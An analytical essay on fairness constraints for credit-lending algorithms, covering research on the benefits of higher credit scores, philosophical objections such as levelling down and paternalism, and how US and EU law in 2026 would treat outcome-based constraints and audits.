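A credit score estimates risk for lenders. A higher score can improve someone's life by getting them cheaper credit, and American landlords and some employers look at credit reports too. How much a higher score helps is an empirical question.

American credit bureaus delete the record of a Chapter 13 bankruptcy after seven years and a Chapter 7 bankruptcy after ten. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019) used this difference in *Bad Credit, No Problem?* to measure the effects of deletion. Scores immediately rose by 9 points, from an average of 594. Three years later, credit card limits were $1,328 higher, an increase of about half, and card balances were $781 higher. But the estimates rule out a rise of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.4% in earnings.

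This seems to be because an old bankruptcy predicts missed loan payments but is almost no help in predicting how someone will do at work. In Sweden, by contrast, Dobbie and colleagues report that deleting records of default raised employment by about 3 percentage points and earnings by 7%. They suggest that a bad record is a stronger signal there because far fewer households fall behind on debts.

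*The Effects of Medical Debt Relief* (Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a charity cancelled medical debts for 83,401 randomly chosen Americans. Cancellation raised credit scores by an average of 3.4 points and credit limits by $340 where the debt collector would otherwise have reported the debts, but it had no detectable effect on borrowing or financial distress. A survey also found no improvement in health or financial wellness, but it covered patients whose scores had not risen, so it provides little evidence about the value of a higher score.

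Both studies concern small score increases that people did not earn by repaying a loan. A 75-point rise after repayment might have a larger effect. In the South African experiment, by contrast, loans helped people without detectably changing their scores. The research centre J-PAL notes that the experiment had mixed effects on well-being, with fewer symptoms of depression among men but higher perceived stress.

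The model doesn't depend on credit scores, so a lender could track income or savings instead. This answers the objection to credit scores but makes the choice of measure more important.

### Who should choose the measure?

A regulator can only guess what borrowers value, and *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that a fairness rule based on a wrong guess can hurt the group it is supposed to protect. The rule helps as long as the guess and borrowers' actual preferences agree on which group is disadvantaged. The regulator can therefore be wrong about other details, but it needs to ask people enough to identify that group correctly.

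Asking them doesn't remove the conflicts. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), participants discussed a website where lenders choose which borrowers to fund. Recommending loans similar to a lender's earlier ones might keep lenders on the site and so fund more borrowers, but one participant worried that it would also trap lenders in an echo chamber. A designer has to prioritize either the lenders' freedom of choice or the borrowers'.

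*Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) draws on work by Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe, who examine both how an algorithm affects inequality and who has the power to set its objective. A lender that chose its own outcome measure could pick one that its existing policy already improves. Schwöbel and Remmers want ethicists and the people affected to debate the goal. They doubt that their approach suits companies, which plan over shorter periods and rarely exist to change society.

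### When one group gains more than the other

A group can pass every test of improvement and still fall further behind. The table compares four policies from the main five-level example.

| Policy | Change in A's average | Change in B's average | Change in B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising rule | +8.25 | +35.25 | +27.0 |
| Equal opportunity | +8.95 | +26.25 | +17.3 |
| A at the peak of its outcome curve, B as under profit maximisation | +9.75 | +35.25 | +25.5 |
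| A at the peak, no loans to B | +9.75 | 0 | −9.75 |

Someone who cares only about equality has to prefer the last policy, even though it leaves B 35.25 points lower than the third does and A gains nothing. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that fairness research adopted strict egalitarianism by default and therefore causes avoidable harm. An egalitarian can answer that levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall. The philosopher Campbell Brown has pressed critics to explain what they mean by "better in a respect" before they treat the objection as decisive.

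Other theories of justice avoid the problem. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) describes three of them. Maximin aims for the best result for the worst-off group, prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for worse-off groups, and sufficientarianism aims to bring every group up to a minimum. The third policy in the table is at least as good for both groups as any of the others, so none of these theories gives a reason to prefer another policy. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) reports an objection to prioritarianism, that it would keep giving resources to people who squander them. In lending, this could mean repeated loans to the same defaulters.

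Another approach is to compare each group's gain with the most it could have gained. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) develops this idea for prediction errors and proves that no group does worse than under the baseline if the baseline is one of the available options. By this standard the third policy looks almost perfect, because A gets all of its possible gain and B gets 98%. But A's possible gain is small only because its scores are already low, so the standard has the existing inequality built into it.

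A wider gap may also hurt A directly, for example if both groups compete for the same houses. A regulator worried about this should measure access to housing. If the regulator objects to the gap itself, even when it leaves nobody worse off, measuring only A's own condition won't address that objection.

### Refusing a loan for the applicant's own good

Liu and colleagues' outcome-based policy avoids lending to people who are unlikely to benefit, but some of them would want the loan anyway. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines unjustified paternalism as limiting someone, without adequate justification, to the choices that another party thinks best for them. This can happen with AI systems when designers don't understand the goals and values of the people they mean to help. An applicant at level 2 has an even chance of defaulting, but if they would use the money to repair the car they drive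 to work, the loan may be worth the risk to their score.

The evidence on expensive credit supports some of this worry. Karlan and Zinman's marginal applicants benefited on average despite paying 200% interest. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, studied customers of a large payday lender, which offers small, short-term loans at high rates. The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, while the rest were right on average. Borrowers would also pay a significant premium for an incentive to avoid future loans, which suggests they don't fully trust themselves. In the model Allcott and colleagues fitted to these results, banning payday loans lowers welfare, but limiting repeat borrowing might raise it.

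The paternalism objection applies to fewer refusals than it seems to. A profit-maximising lender turns away everyone at level 2 to protect its own money, and people don't call that paternalism. An outcome constraint blocks a loan for the borrower's sake only if the lender would otherwise have made it.

Even then, a constraint on the average gives individual applicants little protection. Of every 100 members of A, 40 are at level 2. A lender that must satisfy demographic parity without lowering A's average lends to 26 of those 40. Each of the 26 can expect to lose 37.5 points, as would each of the 14 it refuses if they received loans. The constraint allows harmful loans as long as the gains of stronger borrowers make up for them, and it excludes people who might have accepted the risk. Telling applicants the odds and letting them decide would respect their choices better than any adjustment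 to the average, although first-time borrowers might still misjudge how long they will stay in debt.

### Outcomes, chances and treatment

Some critics think that fairness concerns how an institution treats people, whatever happens to them later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints that someone is treated worse than others from complaints that someone is treated worse than they deserve. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) makes the second kind of complaint about a bank that refuses an applicant for working in the gig economy and ignores the rest of their finances. It argues that the bank owes each applicant a full evaluation. Any lender that relies on a few recorded traits faces this problem, with or without an outcome constraint.

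In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) first ask what would justify one person ending up better off than another, such as need or responsibility. They then require that people who are equal in that respect have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their group.

The third policy in the table fails this test if the chance of repaying justifies a loan. It approves people at level 3 in group A but refuses people at level 3 in group B, who are just as likely to repay and would gain just as much. In this example the lender can remove the unfairness by approving level 3 in both groups. That costs it about 7% of its maximum profit, compared with 2% for the unequal policy, and raises B's average by 36 points while A still gains 9.75. A single threshold at the borrower's break-even point then gives equal treatment and the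 best average outcome for each group. This solution works only if equal scores mean equal repayment chances in both groups, which was not true of the 2003 credit records.

Judging a lending policy by its outcomes can also give more people access to loans, at least where defaults cost borrowers nothing. In Palit and colleagues' simulation, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan under equal opportunity, while a lender that aimed for equal wealth eventually lent to nearly everyone.

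### What static rules assume about benefit

People who reject outcome criteria as too contestable usually rely on contestable claims of their own. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) treats training a classifier as a welfare problem that gives some weight to each person's well-being. It examines whether fairness constraints improve the welfare of marginalised groups, as they are reputed to.

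Fairness constraints can reduce welfare. *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (2024) describes an algorithm whose only input is the group a person belongs to, in a case where the best policy for welfare is to treat everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Equalised odds rules out this policy. The more the designer's idea of welfare favours equality, the greater the loss from satisfying equalised odds. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies constraints supposedly meant to increase fairness that leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

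Someone who defends demographic parity because it protects group A is making a prediction, which records of what later happened to borrowers could prove wrong. An outcome criterion makes that prediction explicit. This is the best argument for using one, and it holds even if the first measure is badly chosen, because critics can point to what it missed. The argument doesn't work against someone who values equal treatment for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether the standard statistical measures matter for their own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden considers one of them necessary for fairness, while Deborah Hellman regards another only as a sign of possible unfairness. On Hellman's view, an unequal rate is a reason to investigate, and later outcomes are an obvious thing to examine.

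A deeper objection is that outcome constraints accept the conditions that made the groups unequal. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in Aarhus University's *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness Nov 2020* (2020), discusses the claim that people have a right not to have injustice compounded. A decision-maker compounds injustice by using its results to justify a new disadvantage. A lender that refuses people because discrimination left them poor may therefore compound injustice even if the refusal protects their scores. A lender could refuse everyone in group A and still pass a test that forbids only a decline in the group's average score.

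Schwöbel and Remmers think that a good intervention should eventually make itself unnecessary. Their example is the quota for women on company boards, which succeeds only if it helps create conditions in which women would win the seats without it. A lender has limited power to do this. In the five-level example, with score levels 75 points apart, group B's average starts about 124 points above A's, and no lending policy can raise A's average by more than 9.75 points in one round. A larger gain in that round would require a change in the borrowers' circumstances, such as higher wages, or in the loans themselves, such as repayments that people can postpone when they lose a job.

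## Would the law let a lender use such a constraint?

No US lending law prohibits a lender from requiring that its applicants' average score not fall. This requirement raises legal problems when it protects a group defined by race or sex, because someone then has to know who belongs to the group. What the law allows depends on whether the lender uses that knowledge to decide on applications, to train its classifier, or only to check the results.

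The main US statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to ban credit discrimination by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. Lawyers distinguish treating people differently because of such a characteristic (disparate treatment) from harming a group disproportionately through a neutral policy without adequate justification (disparate impact).

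### Separate thresholds for each group

Many of the policies in the theoretical work set one threshold per group. Valdrighi and colleagues define a lending policy this way so that the lender can allow for existing differences between the groups' scores. A US lender that set separate thresholds by race would be practising disparate treatment. The official commentary in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) permits age as the only protected characteristic in a credit-scoring system, and the system may not count it against an elderly applicant. A lender could therefore lower its threshold for people over 62, but not for Black applicants or for women.

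In the five-level example, this rules out approving level 3 in group A while refusing it in group B. The lender could still lawfully approve level 3 in both groups, though it would lose more profit. A shared threshold also works less well where equal scores don't mean equal chances of repayment.

Regulation B used to provide an exception to this. Under a special purpose credit programme, a for-profit lender could reserve loans for a group, including a racial group, that its ordinary standards served badly. The 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. For a programme based on another protected characteristic, such as religion, the lender needs evidence that each borrower would otherwise have been refused credit because of that characteristic. Few lenders would want to document this about themselves. The ban doesn't cover programmes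 run by non-profit organisations or authorised by law. In August 2026 seven federal agencies also withdrew their joint guidance on these programmes, in the *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026).

### Group data used only in training

ELF, the algorithm by Weber and colleagues, uses group membership to test whether a classifier meets the constraint, but the classifier uses only the other features to make decisions. Changing only an applicant's race on the form would not change the decision.

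The Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) contains reasoning that helps such a lender. It argues that discrimination occurs only when the protected characteristic is a conscious factor in the creditor's decision, and that a decision made without regard to race would come out the same for an applicant of another race. The Supreme Court also helps the lender in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, where it said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

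But both agencies also treat some neutral criteria as intentional discrimination. The CFPB commentary covers criteria that work as proxies for a protected characteristic if the lender designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. The Justice Department includes any neutral trait that a lender chose because it expected a correlation with a protected one. ELF's search might give more weight to rent payments because this improves the outcome for group A. A rejected applicant from group B could call that a proxy designed to advantage A.

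A court's view could depend on the form of the constraint. A lender that required every group's average to hold steady could say it intended to protect everyone equally. A constraint for only one racial group would be harder to defend. Neither agency's text directly addresses this kind of training, so a lender that adopted it would be taking a legal risk of unknown size.

The safest course is to define the protected group by something other than race or sex. A lender could, without any data on race, apply a no-decline constraint to applicants with a lot of instalment debt, the kind of borrower whose scores fell in the St. Louis experiment. This would protect only those members of a racial group who also had a lot of instalment debt, and a lender that chose debt as a stand-in for race would face the proxy problem again.

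ELF also needs past decisions that were partly random. Chance isn't a protected characteristic, so ECOA doesn't forbid a lottery whose odds are the same for every race. But Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, so a lender would have to explain truthfully that it approves only some applicants in a certain range.

### Group data used only to check results

A lender that only audits its outcomes avoids most of the disparate-treatment problem, but it may not know its borrowers' race. Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about race. The main exception is mortgage lenders, who have to ask so that regulators can monitor them. A lender may also ask as part of a self-test, a study designed to check its compliance with ECOA. But if ECOA doesn't cover a policy's effects, a study of what happened to Black borrowers two years later is harder to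 describe as a compliance check.

Other lenders have to estimate race, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Several companies and trade groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using such estimates. It declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* calls the method "dodgy" and cites criticism that it is often wrong about racial minorities.

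Such errors can reverse the result of an audit. In the five-level example, demographic parity lowers A's average by 5.25 points and raises B's by 35.25. If a share w of the people whom the auditor labels as A are really typical members of B, then

measured change for A = (1 − w) · (−5.25) + w · 35.25

This is positive when w exceeds 13%. With 30% of the labels wrong, the auditor would report a gain of 6.9 points for a group that had declined.

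### Disparate impact in late 2026

For almost fifty years, Regulation B indicated that a neutral policy could violate ECOA through its effects. The CFPB removed that language in a rule published on 22 April 2026, effective 90 days later. It argued that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and, unlike the Fair Housing Act, contains no wording about the consequences of a lender's actions. Opponents replied that committee reports from 1976 show Congress wanted courts to look at effects.

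In June the Justice Department reached the same conclusion as the CFPB. Its Office of Legal Counsel had informally advised in 2018 that ECOA could reasonably be read to cover disparate impact, but at that time courts deferred to agencies' reasonable interpretations, a practice the Supreme Court has since ended. In August the FTC announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims of any kind, although it will still pursue disparate treatment under ECOA. The housing department has taken related action, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*.

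Whether ECOA covers disparate impact is still unsettled. The Supreme Court has never ruled on it, and by the CFPB's count two federal appeals courts have recognised disparate impact under ECOA, while two more have assumed it without deciding. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second such case. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact still stands, and some state laws cover it too.

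Restoring the effects test would not by itself create a test of delayed impact. Disparate-impact analysis usually compares how often lenders approve each group, and on what terms. One rule of thumb, borrowed from employment law, treats a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as a warning sign. Applied to the five-level example, with A at 16% of applicants, it gives these results:

| Policy | A's selection rate as a share of B's | Four-fifths rule | Δμ_A |
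|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising rule | 25% | fails | +8.25 |
| Most profitable policy that satisfies the rule (64% of A, 80% of B) | 80% | passes | +0.75 |
| Demographic parity | 100% | passes | −5.25 |

The policy that fails is the best of the three for group A's average score. A lender that did just enough to pass would eliminate most of the group's gain.

### Does any US rule look at what happens afterwards?

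ECOA covers every aspect of a credit transaction. The list on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page includes things the lender does after the lending decision, such as servicing, collection and the termination of credit, but it does not include the borrower's later finances.

The closest US requirement applies to scoring systems that use age. Their owners must periodically check that the scores still predict risk, for example by calculating the delinquency rate in each score band. In the five-level example, half the borrowers at level 2 default under demographic parity, as their scores predict, so the system would pass this check even while group A's average fell.

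A special purpose credit programme comes slightly closer, because its written plan must set either an end date or a time for the lender to reconsider whether the programme is still needed. That review concerns the need for credit, so the lender could complete it without finding out whether earlier loans had helped.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. Since the Digital Omnibus amended the Act in 2026, the duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027. They will apply to systems already in use by then only if the design later changes significantly. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own system has both sets. Four of the duties bear on later effects:

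- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life.
- **Feedback loops (Article 15).** If a system keeps learning after release, the provider has to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs.
- **Monitoring after release (Article 72).** The provider has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance to check that it still meets the Act's requirements.
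- **Impact assessment (Article 27).** Before first using a credit-scoring system, the lender has to identify the groups it is likely to affect, the specific harms they risk, and what it will do if those harms occur.

Article 27 comes closest to addressing delayed impact. In the assessment it requires, a lender could name widespread defaults among low-scoring borrowers as a specific harm, and the provider might then have good reason to look for them when monitoring the system. But the assessment is a forecast, and the Act doesn't expressly require anyone to compare it with what later happened to the group. The provider does have to review how the system has performed, but the purpose is to check the system's compliance.

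The rule on feedback loops would apply to a system that refused group A too often and then learned from records in which A had few successful borrowers, but not to the loop in the 2018 lending model. In that model, a borrower's score falls after a default because they have become a worse risk, so the new score is accurate. The loop comes from the change in the borrower's finances, and correcting bias in the data would not break it.

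Another EU law, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, deals more directly with the borrower's interests. From 20 November 2026, lenders must assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt, and may lend only if the borrower is likely to meet the loan's obligations. Lending at level 2, where half of borrowers default, would be hard to reconcile with that rule. The directive protects borrowers individually, before the loan is made, and does not require lenders to count outcomes by group afterwards.

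EU equality law covers indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, so a lender there has a stronger reason to examine group results than one under the new US rule. Setting separate thresholds by race would still generally be direct discrimination, though national law may leave limited room for positive action. The AI Act lets providers process data on race in training and audits to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. It is unclear whether a fall in a group's credit scores counts as bias. The safeguards also require providers to delete the data once they have corrected the bias, which could make it difficult to run a study that needs data on people's race two years later.

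### What a regulator would need

To measure delayed impact, a regulator would have to follow refused applicants as well as borrowers and link records that different organisations hold. In the United States the position is roughly this:

| Information | Who holds it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Application, score and decision | the lender | Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications for only 25 months |
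| Repayment of the loan | the lender | exists only for approved applicants |
| Later credit scores and other debts | credit bureaus | their files don't record race |
| Later income and savings | tax authorities, employers and banks | no routine link to loan applications |
| Race | mortgage lenders and government agencies | most other lenders may not ask |

Two years is a sensible minimum for tracking outcomes, roughly the period the 2003 credit records covered. A lender that deleted its applications as soon as Regulation B allowed would leave a regulator about one month to match them with two-year outcomes. Seven years would cover the whole time a delinquency stays on a credit report.

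From 1 January 2028, lenders must comply with a revised CFPB rule on collecting small-business lending data, but these data will help less than they might have. According to the CFPB's summary, the revision dropped pricing and reasons for denial from the data collected, and excluded merchant cash advances, small-dollar transactions and agricultural loans. The remaining data describe applications and don't show what happens to a business after the lender's decision.

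For a 2007 report to Congress on credit scoring, the Federal Reserve linked a national sample of credit files to Social Security records that included race. The 2003 scores used by Hardt and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues come from that work. A government body could link a lender's applications in the same way and return only group averages, so the lender would never learn anyone's race.

Averages alone are not enough to train a classifier, because the search has to test many candidate models. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed one solution in *Blind Justice* (2018), which uses encryption to let a lender train a model under a fairness constraint without seeing the sensitive data. This would protect applicants' privacy, but it would not answer a plaintiff who objected to the purpose of the training.

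In the EU, the authorities that enforce the AI Act will be able to demand the data sets used to develop a high-risk system. These will contain later outcomes only if the developer collected them.

### Proposals to regulate by outcome

In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis argues that regulators should stop concentrating on which inputs a lending algorithm uses. She proposes that a regulator run the algorithm on a set of borrowers and compare the resulting prices across groups. A great advantage of this test is that the regulator can run it before the lender uses the algorithm on anyone. This is possible only because the "outcomes" it compares are the algorithm's own outputs, so the test can't detect whether the loans later do harm.

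A regulator could model a test of delayed impact on the form used by Weber and colleagues. The regulator would choose the outcome, the baseline τ and the acceptable risk of error δ, and the lender would have to show from past records that its new classifier met the constraint. No US or EU agency has adopted such a test for lending.

The FTC's main objection to judging lenders by group results is that lenders will balance their results by race to protect themselves. This objection has less force against a rule that no group's average may fall, because that rule doesn't require equal results. But measuring the results would still involve sorting people by race, which the FTC also rejects.

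The FTC also quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's complaint that supporters of disparate impact blame an institution for disparities that arose outside it. The problem is greater for delayed outcomes, because wages, rents and illness have two years to affect them. Using the existing classifier's results as the baseline would remove much of the problem, if the records allow a fair comparison.

Cost is another objection. The Justice Department cites an estimate, from a declaration in a lawsuit against the CFPB, that reading disparate impact into a single statute can cost a company more than $1 million a year. The CFPB adds that such liability may burden developers of AI models that could expand access to credit. Consumer groups disagreed, telling the CFPB that effects matter most with AI because intent is so hard to prove. Following applicants for two years would presumably cost more than comparing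 approval rates, and small lenders might never have enough loans to give a clear answer.

Liability for unequal approval rates also encourages a lender to approve more of group A, whereas liability for falling scores encourages it to approve fewer, because refusing everyone is the surest way to avoid a decline. A regulator could impose both, but in the five-level example this leaves the lender a narrow range. If it keeps lending to 80% of B, the four-fifths rule requires it to approve at least 64% of A, and the no-decline rule allows at most 66%. Anywhere in that range, A gains less than one point.
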